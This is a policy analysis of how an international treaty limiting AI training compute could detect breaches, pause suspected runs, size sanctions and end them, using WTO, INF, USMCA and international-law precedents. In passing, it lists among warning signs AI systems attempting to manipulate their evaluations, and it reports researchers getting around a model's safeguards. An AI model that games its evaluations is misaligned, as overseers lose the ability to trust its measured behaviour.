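Physical construction could take longer still. Finke gives four months as the record time for building a frontier data centre. If the leader had dismantled its facilities and needed that long to replace them, only about one month would remain for procedure at the start of the pause. An agreement under which states dismantle computing capacity therefore needs a faster procedure than one that leaves it in place under monitoring, unless the follower has also dismantled its own capacity.

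### What the example leaves out

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. Small changes to those values can move the dates by many months. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement can't hold even on the first day.

The follower's strength matters as much. In the main example, its own research produces as much as 1.7% of the leader's computing capacity would, and it relies on diffusion for most of its early progress. If diffusion supplied only 41% of that progress and the follower's own research supplied the rest, the initial catch-up time would be 7.6 months, leaving about three weeks for procedure. A follower with as much computing capacity as the leader and no help from diffusion would catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start at the assumed monitoring cost.

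Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, which is close to Gan's six-month lag. To set a deadline, negotiators would need to know, besides the lag, how much of China's progress depends on American work and how quickly China could continue alone. The two governments would probably disagree about both.

Other assumptions make the time available for the check look too short. The follower in the model secretly resumes its entire national research programme. A follower that cheated in a single warehouse would use only part of its chips, so it should take longer to catch up. Gan also assumes that the leader loses its strategic position if it is overtaken. Yet in his calibration, a leader that stayed paused for the full 36 months would still be the first to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A state that cared only about reaching that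 level first would have less reason to rush its response.

The leader can also cheat. In the main example, the follower always has 12 months to respond, but the leader's research capacity grows during the pause too. If a secret advance equal to the first 12 months of full-speed development would give the leader a decisive advantage, the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4, even with no response delay. An agreement with the same deadline for both countries would have to use the shorter window.

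Gan's model leaves out false alarms, which is its largest omission for a study of procedure. Every finding in the model is true and public, so the leader has no reason to investigate before responding. In the invented example of routine checks, only 8% of first alarms were correct. Under an actual agreement, sorting true alarms from false ones would take time, and Gan's model can't be used to estimate how much. It can be used to set an upper limit on how long the procedure may take, but not to show that inspectors could work reliably within that limit.

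False alarms would also change the payoffs. If a country might lose the agreement because of a mistake, it would value cooperation less and probably pay less for monitoring. The critical window could then be longer, leaving less time for the checks that prevent such mistakes. Gan acknowledges that false findings could make agreement harder and that accounting for them would require a richer model.

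In the model, the only response is to restart development. The leader will do this only if racing is better for it than watching the follower advance, as it is with payoffs of 1.0 and 0.6. If both governments believe a race is likely to end in catastrophe, the leader may prefer to stay paused, and the follower can expect this.

Gan tests this with the higher risks in his scenario, where a race from the start has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The threat to restart the race is not credible for the first 6.1 months of the pause, until safety research has made a race less dangerous. At the assumed monitoring cost, the agreement can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. MIRI's researchers also regard a race as deadly, so restarting one would make little sense to them as a punishment. Sabotage or a military strike on the cheating state's chips would have a different delay and different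 costs, so Gan's numbers do not apply to those responses.

### Why stopping a run needs its own deadline

An agreement should have one deadline for stopping a suspected run and another for answering a breach. The first depends almost entirely on the number and speed of the chips, and the second on how quickly a rival can turn cheating into a lasting lead. With a single deadline of three days, the deciding body would have to authorise sanctions on very weak evidence. A single deadline of 50 days would allow a proper inspection, but the warehouse could finish 17 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP before the procedure ended.

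The deadline for stopping a run should depend on the size of the site. If H100 chips run at 40% of peak speed, the number of days they need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP is 29,000 divided by the number of chips. The deadline would have to be shorter than that, because the run may have started long before the alarm and the chips may work faster than assumed. For the largest sites, no council could meet in time, so the agreement would have to authorise someone in advance to order a stop.

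Separate deadlines also allow the agreement to require less certainty for stopping a run than for imposing a sanction. B would lose only some days of computing if a stop proved mistaken, so A could request one on evidence still too weak for a sanction. But A could use repeated requests to disrupt B's legitimate work, so the power to stop a run would need its own limits.

The deadline for answering a breach can be longer, but it should shorten as the pause continues. Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens over time, an earlier scheduled restart, or additional safeguards. In his main example, a 50-day limit on the procedure would work for about the first year. After that, the parties would have to shorten it, cut the cost of monitoring, or limit the growth of computing capacity. Against the stronger follower, which catches up in 7.6 months, 50 days would be too long from the start.

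## What a state may do before a breach is declared

Some treaties have no rules for what an injured state may do before a breach is found, and others have no designated body to make that finding. In either case, general international law lets State A respond on its own judgment if it suspects State B of a breach, but A is responsible for that response if B turns out to have complied. An agreement on AI compute can offer A a safer option, such as a temporary pause of the suspected cluster while inspectors find out what it is being used for.

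### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an obligation but is lawful because it responds to another state's earlier breach. If state B trains a model above the agreed limit, state A might withhold payments or access that it owes B until B complies. The *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, are the main statement of the rules. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them.

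According to the commentary of the International Law Commission (2001), a state that relies on its own assessment of a breach acts "at its own risk", and an honest mistake is no defence. Suppose state A withholds what it owes state B because it believes B is using a warehouse of computers for a prohibited training run. If inspectors later find that the computers were being used for weather forecasting, A has broken international law by withholding what it owed.

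Articles 49 to 51 and 53 limit what A may do even when it is right about the breach. A may try to make B comply or repair the damage, but not to punish B, and it must stop once B has done so. The response must be in proportion to the injury, and A must keep taking part in any dispute procedure that binds both states. A may not use force, so the airstrikes among MIRI's Protective Actions can't be countermeasures and would need another legal basis, such as self-defence.

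Two further restrictions make it hard for A to respond by lifting its own training limit. A should choose a reversible measure if an effective one is available, and it can't undo a training run. A countermeasure also excuses A from its obligations only towards the state that broke the rules. In a treaty with many parties, A owes its restraint to State C as well, and B's cheating does not release A from that obligation.

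A state may take an unfriendly action that breaks none of its obligations, which lawyers call retorsion, without a prior breach by the other state. Embargoes are often retorsion. Whether a state may stop selling chips to another therefore depends on whether it has promised to sell them.

Article 52 requires A to call on B to comply, announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate, though A can do all of this on the same day. A may skip the announcement and the offer for urgent measures that preserve its rights. The Commission had in mind a state that empties its accounts in A's banks before A can freeze them. B could similarly copy a half-trained model out of a data centre it rents in A's territory. A could freeze that data centre quickly, but the law of countermeasures does not allow it to enter a warehouse in B's territory.

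If the breach has ceased and the case is before a court that can bind both sides, A must suspend its countermeasures. A tribunal whose members have not yet been appointed does not count, and neither does a political body such as the UN Security Council. B also loses this protection if it fails to cooperate in good faith, for instance by not appearing. B therefore can't block A's countermeasures by leaving a tribunal seat unfilled, as a losing party can at the WTO.

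A complaint before the Executive Council in MIRI's drafts would probably not suspend A's right to take countermeasures under Article 52, because the council is made up of governments and is not a court. But states can replace these rules by treaty, as the WTO's members did when they made retaliation depend on permission. The International Law Commission justified suspending countermeasures during a court case on the ground that the court can order provisional measures that serve much the same purpose. By that reasoning, negotiators who want to bar A from acting before a finding should give it a substitute.

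### The Air Services case

A 1946 agreement and a 1960 exchange of notes allowed American airlines to fly from the US west coast to Paris via London. In 1978 Pan American announced a service on which passengers would change to a smaller plane in London. France objected that the agreement did not allow the change of plane, as IILJ's *Air Services Agreement Case* (2016) explains. That May, French police sent one of the planes back to London with its passengers still on board.

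On 4 May the United States proposed binding arbitration and asked that the flights continue in the meantime, according to Quimbee's *Case concerning the Air Services Agreement of 27 March 1946*. It also began pressuring French airlines, and eventually ordered Air France to stop flying to Los Angeles from 12 July. The two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July, and the order never took effect.

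The tribunal ruled on 9 December, about seven months after the American proposal. Its decision, published as the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), held that France had broken the agreement and that the American response was not clearly disproportionate. The response would have cost the French airlines more than Pan American had lost, but the tribunal also considered the principle at stake for American air policy. One of the three arbitrators, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts that the response was proportionate.

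The award includes the remark that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation". The International Law Commission warns against reading this remark too broadly, because France was actually in breach and the tribunal never decided that a mistaken belief would have been enough.

Even a state that is right about a breach may respond unlawfully. Hungary broke a 1977 agreement with Czechoslovakia by refusing to complete a joint dam project, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the Danube. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found that Hungary's refusal was unjustified, but that the diversion was also unlawful because it was disproportionate.

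The Air Services dispute was easier than the warehouse case in two respects. Both governments knew what the airline was doing and disagreed only about whether the agreement allowed it, and flights can resume the day after a ruling. In the warehouse case, A would have to guess at the facts, and if it trained a large model as a countermeasure, it would still have the model even if it lost the dispute.

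### Suspending the treaty, and the end of the INF Treaty

A could also suspend the treaty itself. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (official British text, FCDO, 1980) allows this after a "material breach", which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. In a treaty between two states, the other party may then suspend or end all or part of it. In a larger treaty, a party may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. This rule suits arms control, where one state's cheating can endanger all the others, and it would let A suspend its obligations to C as well as to B.

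Article 65 requires A to notify the other parties, give its reasons and wait at least three months, except in cases of "special urgency", which the convention does not define. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. The warehouse could finish about 30 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in three months, so A would almost certainly claim urgency.

The United States used suspension against Russia under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001. The two sides could discuss compliance in a joint commission, but the commission could not decide who was right. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made its own accusations, including that American missile-defence launchers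 in Romania could fire cruise missiles.

On 4 December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and gave it 60 days to return to compliance. In January, Russia displayed the launch canister of the disputed missile, the 9M729, and said its range was 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's limit. American officials replied that a display could not prove the missile's range. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia also suspended its obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

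The 60 days were shorter than the three months in Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, although the United States has never ratified the convention. Nobody ever ruled on either side's accusations. Most of the world could rely only on what the two governments and their allies said.

Washington waited four and a half years after publicly accusing Russia of a breach before it suspended the missile treaty. It could wait that long because a new missile adds to a rival's strength gradually. A government that expected to be overtaken within a year would have much less time to respond. Suspension also freed Russia to deploy the missile openly. If A suspended a compute agreement because of one warehouse, B could start training in all its declared data centres as well.

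### Temporary measures during the check

A temporary measure leaves the rest of the agreement in force. The table compares four measures that A might request on the day it files its complaint.

| Measure | What it stops | Cost if B has complied | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra monitoring | Nothing by itself, but it preserves evidence | Staff time and some exposure of secrets | Sites nobody has found |
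| Pause of a declared cluster | The suspected run | Idle chips and late projects | Undeclared chips, and models B has already copied elsewhere |
| Hold on chip deliveries | Growth in B's computing capacity | Late deliveries and lost sales | Chips that B already has, makes itself or smuggles |
| Withheld hardware key | All work on chips that need the key | Idle chips, including those that serve the public | Chips without the lock |

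Extra monitoring costs so little that a complaint could trigger it automatically. Inspectors could install more power meters, preserve the logs and watch what leaves the building. Watching what leaves matters most if training is then paused. An operator can save the state of a training run and restart it later, which makes a pause reversible. But the saved state of a model with 100 billion parameters takes up only one or two terabytes, so an engineer could carry it to another site on a portable drive.

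Mistakenly pausing 10,000 chips for two weeks would waste about $3 million of their value. At the price in MIRI's drafts, the chips cost about $310 million, so each idle day wastes about $214,000 if they last four years. This estimate excludes staff, power contracts and the lead that a company loses over its competitors. The cost is higher if the chips also answer customers' questions. An order could exempt that work, but inspectors would then need a way to check that B was not training under the exemption.

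On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person. The company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. This was a domestic order about access to finished models, with no treaty involved, but it shows what can go wrong when a government orders a stop before explaining why.

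The order came after Amazon researchers reported getting around Fable 5's safeguards. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that it remains unclear whether any third party had validated their claim. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern, and that other available models could do the same things. Rasser says public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days, while the Atlantic Council gives the date as 1 July. Access returned after a private agreement in which Anthropic promised, among other things, to report malicious activity and to limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations.

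So a measure aimed at foreign users stopped everyone, and it ended when the company accepted new conditions, without any public finding on the original claim. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers designed for such cases and proportionate remedies. An international agreement would need these even more, since B would suspect from the start that A was really trying to slow a competitor.

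### Holding back chips

A hold on deliveries limits how many chips B can add during the check, which matters if the check takes months, but it does nothing about a run already under way. A can easily reverse the hold by delivering the chips later, though B will have lost the use of them in the meantime.

American export rules already contain points at which officials could apply a hold. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has considered exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case, and a third party must test the chips in the United States before they leave (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). A bill that a House committee advanced the same month would give Congress 30 days to review, and possibly block, each licence for advanced chips. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s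 for 2026. If deliveries were spread evenly over the year, a 30-day hold would delay about 164,000 chips, 16 times as many as the warehouse contains. A hold can therefore harm a compliant B far more than pausing the one site under suspicion would.

B can get around it, however. The American rule of November 2026 addresses two of the routes that concern US officials. It covers overseas data centres that sell large amounts of computing to Chinese companies remotely, and it requires licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might pass the chips on, as GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate* reports. *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* (Wang, 2026) reports that the rule also gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards. Under a treaty, a stated reason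 and an end date would have to replace that discretion, because otherwise B could not tell a temporary hold from ordinary trade policy.

B may also retaliate against a lawful hold. Semafor's *China warns US against AI sanctions* reports that China promised "all necessary measures" after the US threatened to penalise Chinese firms for allegedly copying American models by training on their outputs.

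Some proposals would use this kind of pressure before any agreement exists. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to obtain a mutual one. Such a threat needs no breach, since its purpose is to get China to negotiate. But the United States would have to resume chip deliveries after signing, or it would have none to suspend if it later suspected a breach.

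### Keys to each other's chips

A hardware key would work faster than any of these. With the keys Finke describes, A could stop a declared cluster in B without sending anyone there. If the keys expired every few days, the cluster would stop unless A renewed its key. B would gain nothing by stalling, because its own chips would be idle.

A hostile or mistaken shutdown would also disrupt hospitals and banks if their systems ran on the same chips. Baker and colleagues urge caution with verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

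To illustrate the drawback of that protection with invented numbers, suppose A and a neutral body each hold a key to B's cluster. If B is cheating, A withholds its key 95% of the time and the neutral body 80% of the time. If B is innocent, each withholds its key by mistake 5% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Cheating B stopped | Innocent B stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either can stop the cluster | 99% | 9.75% |
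| Both must agree to stop it | 76% | 0.25% |

The second rule cuts mistaken stops by a factor of 39, but almost a quarter of violations continue. An agreement could use the first rule for stops of two or three days and the second for longer ones.

Keys also have no effect on chips without the lock. These would include most chips sold before an agreement, unless B retrofitted or surrendered them, and any that B made in secret. None of the four measures stops work at a warehouse that B has never declared and will not open. If B is cheating, a declaration-based pause might even help it look cooperative while work continues at the hidden site.

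In such a case, the agreement could protect A's position by pausing the time limit on A's right to respond while the check runs, and by letting A prepare to restart its own development without crossing any limit. Restart delays are damaging in Gan's model, so permission to keep a facility staffed and ready could be very valuable. A would have to announce these preparations, because B would see them by satellite anyway and might mistake them for cheating.

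### How a labor dispute delays the customs bill

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) combines a temporary measure with a fast check. Under its Rapid Response Labor Mechanism, the United States can complain that a particular Mexican factory denies its workers the right to organise and bargain collectively. To do so, it needs only a good-faith belief that this is happening.

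The United States may delay the final settlement of customs accounts for the factory's goods as soon as it asks Mexico to review the factory. The goods still cross the border, but importers don't yet know the final amount they will owe. Annex 31-A of the agreement sets the deadlines for the steps that follow.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Mexico says whether it will review the factory | 10 days |
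| Mexico finishes its review and tries to fix any problem | 45 days from the request |
| The two governments agree on further remedies, if needed | 10 days |
| If they can't agree, the secretariat draws a three-member panel by lot | 3 business days |
| The panel visits the factory, if Mexico consents | 30 days |
| The panel decides | 30 days after the visit |
| The United States gives notice before it imposes a penalty | 5 business days |

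The whole procedure, including a few smaller steps, should take four to five months. The United States can penalize only at the end, by withdrawing the goods' tariff preference, imposing fines or, for repeat offenders, refusing the goods entry.

By early 2025 the United States had used the USMCA's Rapid Response Labor Mechanism more than 30 times, and only a few cases had reached a panel. The first case, in May 2021, concerned a General Motors plant in Silao, Mexico, where officials had halted a vote on a union contract after some ballots were destroyed. In July the United States and Mexico agreed on a new vote under observation, and in August the workers rejected the contract. The open customs accounts for the plant's goods and the publicity both gave the company a reason to settle quickly.

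The mechanism is slower when the facts or the law are in dispute. The United States complained about the San Martín mine in June 2023, and the panel ruled in April 2024 that it lacked jurisdiction. If a temporary measure begins on the first day of such a case, importers may bear it for ten months before the complainant loses, and the annex does not compensate them.

The American customs bonds in the bananas dispute were meant to preserve a claim in much the same way, but they broke WTO rules because the members had never agreed to allow such measures. Here Mexico consented in advance, but the terms were unequal because Mexico can complain about an American workplace only if an American labor board order already applies there. The United States and China would presumably insist on equal rights.

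Goods can cross a border during a customs review because a later duty can cancel the profit from them. A compute agreement could not copy this arrangement directly, because no later payment would take a trained model away from the state under review. The nearest equivalent would be to let the training run continue under seal, so that the state could not use or copy the model until inspectors had finished. A compliant state would face only a delay in releasing the model. But inspectors would have to control every copy, and the arrangement would not satisfy anyone who thinks the training itself is dangerous.

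### Preventing abuse of the power to pause

A state can take a reversible step on weaker evidence than it would need for a sanction. By the earlier formula, even a single routine alarm, which is correct 8% of the time, justifies a pause if waiting would do more than about 11 times as much harm as a mistaken pause. This condition is plausibly met for a short pause of one cluster, but much less plausibly for a month-long hold on all deliveries.

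However, a low standard means that most pauses will hit innocent sites. In the earlier example, about ten of the 11 alarms a country gets each month would be false. If each of those ten paused a cluster for a week, the country would lose 70 cluster-days a month. For a country with 100 declared clusters, this is a little over 2% of its computing time, which its government might accept for the sake of the agreement. No government would accept the 23% loss that a country with ten clusters would face.

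The more serious objection is that A may request pauses in bad faith. If each of the 20 challenge inspections a year in MIRI's drafts came with a two-week pause, A could keep B's best cluster idle for 280 days a year without proving a breach. It could also time its requests for the weeks before B's companies planned to finish an important model.

Automatic expiry limits the damage any one request can do. A pause might end after seven days unless an independent official certified a reason to extend it. This rule alone would tempt B to keep inspectors out until the pause ended, so the agreement could extend the pause by a day for each day B refused access. A would need new evidence to pause the same cluster again.

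With Wagman's agreed warning signs, some pauses would start automatically, without the accuser having to decide. A meter can show a jump in computing within hours. Other signs on her list require judgment, such as AI systems taking over more AI research or making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their evaluations, and the two governments could argue about those for weeks. Only signs that an instrument can measure would suit an automatic pause, and the rest would have to go through the ordinary complaint process.

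Compensation would remedy honest mistakes and make B more willing to accept a low standard of evidence, but it would not deter a government that wanted to hold up a rival. A could pay a deposit with its request and lose it if the inspectors found nothing. Leaving the warehouse's chips idle for two weeks cost about $3 million, and a state in a race for AI might be willing to pay that.

State A would find it harder to gain from a false complaint against B if A had to idle the same number of its own chips for the same period, because the pause would slow both sides about equally. A could still pick chips that it hardly needed, so B or the independent official should choose them. The matching pause would also slow A when its complaint was correct, so the agreement could exempt each state's first one or two requests for a pause each year.

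Under the USMCA, if Mexico thinks the United States has used the labor mechanism in bad faith, it can take the matter to an ordinary dispute panel. If it wins, it can bar the United States from using the mechanism for two years. In a compute agreement, barring A from requesting a pause for two years would be dangerous, because B could cheat knowing that nobody could stop its clusters in time. A shorter ban, or a rule that the neutral body must approve A's requests during those two years, would punish the abuse without leaving A defenceless.

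## Setting the size of sanctions and deciding when they end

Suppose State A has sanctioned State B after a finding that it broke the agreement. Six weeks later, B announces that it has shut the warehouse down and asks A to lift the sanction, but A does not believe B. Somebody again has to check a claim before anyone can act on it. This time a slow check harms B, because the sanction usually continues in the meantime.

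The agreement must also specify how large the sanction may be. Otherwise, the two governments will dispute its size as well as the facts. If the sanction is too small, B can accept it and train the model anyway.

### How the WTO measures retaliation

Retaliation at the WTO must be equivalent to the harm, and arbitrators settle disputes over the amount under Article 22.7. *What If?* (Prusa, Mavroidis and Balistreri, 2021) explains that arbitrators usually calculate how much trade the complainant lost by comparing its actual trade with what it would have been if the losing member had never adopted the unlawful measure. If a complainant sold $70 million of goods a year and would have sold $100 million without the measure, it may retaliate against $30 million of trade a year. The bananas award of $191.4 million was also based on a hypothetical alternative. According to *What If?*, arbitrators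 cannot award more than the complainant requested, which gives the complainant a reason to request a high amount.

Scholars dispute whether this produces real equivalence. Spamann, in *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, questions whether any sensible basis for the comparison exists. Grossman and Sykes, in *'Optimal' Retaliation in the WTO*, ask what economic content the word "equivalent" can have. An exporter that loses $30 million in sales loses less than that in profit, and a retaliatory tariff also hurts buyers in the country that imposes it. Still, trade statistics give the arbitrators a starting figure.

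There is no such number for a forbidden training run, because A's exports do not fall when B trains a model. A's loss is a higher risk of an accident, an attack or a lasting disadvantage, and most of it lies in the future. The arbitrators could imagine what would have happened without the run, but they could not look up what A would have gained.

Equivalence would also be a poor deterrent. Let G be what B gains from a forbidden model, S the cost of the sanction to B, and d the chance that inspectors catch B. If B keeps the model when caught, cheating stops being worthwhile only when

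S > G / d

If B loses the whole gain when caught, the condition is

S > G × (1 − d) / d

If the chance of detection, d, is one in three, B's loss from the sanction must be three times its gain in the first case and twice its gain in the second. WTO members mostly complain about published laws, which are much easier to detect than a secret training run, so in WTO disputes d is close to 1 and a sanction equal to the gain is almost enough.

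Negotiators can choose a different standard. *World Trade Organization Remedies and the Assessment of Proportionality* (2007) describes some treaties that provide only for a review, others that allow punitive fines, and others that award damages enforceable in domestic courts. The choice depends on the sanction's purpose. According to *WTO Retaliation Effectiveness and Purposes* (2025), most people think trade retaliation exists to induce compliance, but it can also help the two sides reach a settlement. In an agreement on compute, a sanction might also have to deter other states from committing the same violation.

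### Operations, capabilities or chips

The simplest way to set the size of a sanction is by the number of operations above the limit. If the 10,000 chips in the warehouse ran for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed, B performed about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit in MIRI's drafts. The agreement could make B switch off chips for a multiple of the time it misused them. At Kyoto's rate of 1.3 to 1, the warehouse would stand idle for 39 days. At the earlier estimate of $214,000 a day, this would cost B about $8.3 million, which is little to pay for a model that might change the balance between two powers.

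Energy readings also leave the count uncertain. With the earlier range of 30% to 50% of peak speed, the highest estimate of the excess is about 1.8 times the lowest. Number formats also matter because chips can perform more operations per second with less precise numbers. The treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies therefore uses either the actual number of operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

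Better algorithms also increase the capability gained per FLOP each year. If the threefold yearly improvement mentioned earlier continued, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP two years from now would match one of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. A fixed penalty per FLOP would therefore become more lenient every year.

Inspectors could test B's model and scale the sanction to its capability, which is closer to what A fears. But B would have to hand the model over, and could submit a weaker version. Later training or better tools could also make the model more capable than it was when tested. Article XIII of MIRI's drafts lets the supervising body require evaluations, but only of models from declared training within the limits. These evaluations are meant to show whether the limits need revising.

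Chips are the easiest of the three to count. B could surrender the 10,000 chips in the warehouse, worth about $310 million, plus more depending on the size of the run. This would reduce B's ability to cheat again, which neither a fine nor a test score can do. But it would punish countries unequally. Ten thousand chips might be most of a small country's capacity, but they would be less than 1% of the 1.12 million that Epoch AI attributed to China.

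A workable agreement would probably set penalties in chips, using a schedule with a few steps based on the estimated size of the run. The penalty would be the same within each step, so most errors in the estimate would not change it. Capability tests could determine how closely inspectors watch B afterwards. If the parties fixed the schedule before any dispute, they would not need separate arbitration over the amount.

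### The hormones dispute

Sanctions can be hard to end, as the WTO's members learned in a dispute over beef. The EC banned meat from cattle treated with six growth hormones. In 1998 the members, meeting as the DSB, adopted rulings that the ban broke trade rules because it did not rest on a proper risk assessment. The EC kept the ban, and the United States and Canada imposed sanctions in amounts that arbitrators had set in July 1999.

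In 2003 the EC adopted a new law that banned one of the hormones permanently and the other five provisionally. On 27 October it told the DSB that it had now complied and that three scientific opinions justified the law. According to the WTO Appellate Body, the United States and Canada disagreed and refused to lift their sanctions.

Nobody then asked for a compliance review. According to ASIL's *Hormone Ban in Dispute Again*, the EC assumed that it could not start one, and the United States and Canada declined to. In November 2004 the EC brought a new case against the sanctions themselves. USTR's *Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute* gives the dates:

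| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The EC says it has complied | 27 October 2003 |
| The EC starts a case against the sanctions | 8 November 2004 |
| The DSB sets up a panel | 17 February 2005 |
| The panel reports | 31 March 2008 |
| The Appellate Body reports | 16 October 2008 |
| The DSB adopts both reports | 14 November 2008 |

The EC argued that a state that changes its law should be presumed to be acting in good faith. In its view, the sanctions had to end once it had adopted and announced the new law, and a complainant that still objected had to start a compliance review.

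The WTO panel found that the United States and Canada had broken the WTO's procedural rules by keeping their sanctions after the EC announced that it had complied, without seeking a new ruling. New Zealand warned that this approach would let a state force repeated litigation merely by asserting each time that it had complied. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding. It accepted that the EC had acted in good faith, but a state can act in good faith and still fail to correct a breach. It counted up to eight stages that a complainant may have to complete before it can retaliate, and concluded that a mere announcement could not cancel the result. Sanctions may therefore continue until the state has actually complied and, if the two sides disagree, until a WTO procedure has confirmed it.

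### Who starts the review, and who proves what

The Appellate Body also ruled that either side may start the compliance review. The EC had argued that only the original complainants could do so, although it had requested a review of its own banana rules in December 1998. It pointed out that the United States had not taken part in that review. It also said that it could not list every rule its new law might break, and that a panel could not order the sanctions lifted.

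The Appellate Body answered each point. The sanctioned state needs to address only the faults identified in the original ruling, and the complainant can file its own request if it sees others. If the complainant stays away, the panel decides on the evidence it has, so the complainant risks losing its right to retaliate. Once the DSB adopts a finding of compliance, the authorisation ends automatically, without an order to lift the sanctions.

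The Appellate Body divided the burden of proof the same way whichever side starts the review, because a state would be reluctant to request a review if doing so meant taking on the whole burden. The sanctioned state must describe its new measure clearly and explain how it corrects the faults already found. The complainant must prove anything else, such as a new violation. Brazil had wanted the sanctioned state to have to prove compliance, since that state had been in breach for years.

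At the DSB meeting that adopted the reports, the United States and Canada objected that a duty to start a review without delay would burden members with limited resources. They also argued that the rules did not make a compliance review the only available route (WTO 2008). The objection about resources has some merit for a poor country with few trade lawyers. But without such a duty, the side that benefits from the sanctions can delay the review.

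After five years, the members still did not know whether the EC had complied. The Appellate Body reversed the panel's scientific findings and could not complete the analysis itself. It also found that the institutional ties of two scientific experts had compromised the panel's impartiality. It told both sides to begin a compliance review without delay, and the original rulings against the EC stayed in effect.

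A compute agreement could copy most of this division of labour. B would show that it had shut the warehouse down, and A would have to produce evidence of any second site. Experts would need to be chosen carefully, since B could object to an inspector who had worked for one of A's AI companies. The agreement should also set a deadline for the check and let the sanctions lapse if inspectors miss it, unless B obstructed them. Otherwise A would gain from every delay. To prevent the repeated claims that New Zealand feared, B might have to wait a few months after a failed review before asking for another.

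### How MIRI's drafts end a sanction

Article XII of both MIRI drafts ends a Protective Action, such as sabotage or a military strike, when any one of three things happens:

- The supervising body certifies that the activities have ceased.
- B verifiably surrenders its chip clusters or other assets that could enable superintelligence, or somebody destroys them.
- The acting state decides that the threat has abated and tells the supervising body.

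The third condition lets A stop whenever it likes, so B can rely only on the other two for protection. Neither draft sets a deadline for those two or specifies who verifies a surrender. A separate sentence in the text from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies ends the action upon verification by "AIAI", a body that the treaty does not create. The name presumably refers to the treaty's own agency.

In the coalition draft by Scher and colleagues, the coalition issues the certificate. If the consensus rule applies to the certificate, the United States or China could withhold consent and continue its own operation, just as either could block a finding that its own strike was unjustified.

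Article XI has no clause for ending the measures that the council itself may choose, such as added monitoring or a call for sanctions. The council could presumably lift them by another vote. Under the coalition draft, either the United States or China could keep sanctions on a third country in place by refusing to agree to lift them, much as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto lifting the restored sanctions on Iran.

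The conditions in Article XII also concern B's future conduct, since they require it to stop its activities or lose its hardware. B could finish a forbidden model, switch off the warehouse and qualify for a certificate while keeping the model. The treaty from the book orders a state to halt a run above the limits but has no clause requiring it to delete the result. The council could demand deletion because its list of measures is open-ended, but inspectors would then have to confirm the deletion.

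### Stopping a run does not undo it

A government can end an unlawful tariff by repealing it, but a training run leaves behind a file of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes. A state could send a copy to another site in under three minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

B would need few chips to use that copy. Three H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the model. MIRI's drafts leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, and a cluster of that size could run five copies. B could not serve millions of users this way, but a small team could study the model or use it for planning and research. B might therefore keep much of what it had gained even if it gave up every chip in its declared sites.

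The table sets out what B might claim after a finding.

| B's claim | What inspectors could check | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The run has stopped | Power readings, logs and visits to the site | The same run, resumed elsewhere |
| B has surrendered the chips | Serial numbers and a physical count | Chips that B never declared |
| B has accepted added monitoring | Whether the instruments work and inspectors get access | Sites without instruments |
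| B has deleted the weights at the site | The wiping or destruction of every drive there | Copies made before the inspectors arrived |
| No copy exists anywhere | Transfer records and interviews with staff | A copy that leaves no record and that no witness reports |

Chip surrender is the strongest evidence in the table. Under the treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states update their register of large clusters every 90 days and give the agency 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. A broken or discarded chip still counts as working until the agency certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. These rules would make it hard for B to report chips as scrap and use them elsewhere.

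Inspectors could also confirm part of a deletion by rerunning a segment of the training to check that B had shown them the right model, and then watching B destroy the drives. Similarly, in Greece's case under the Kyoto Protocol, experts could examine the reorganised system before the country returned to emissions trading. But inspectors could not tell from the destroyed drives how many times someone had copied their contents.

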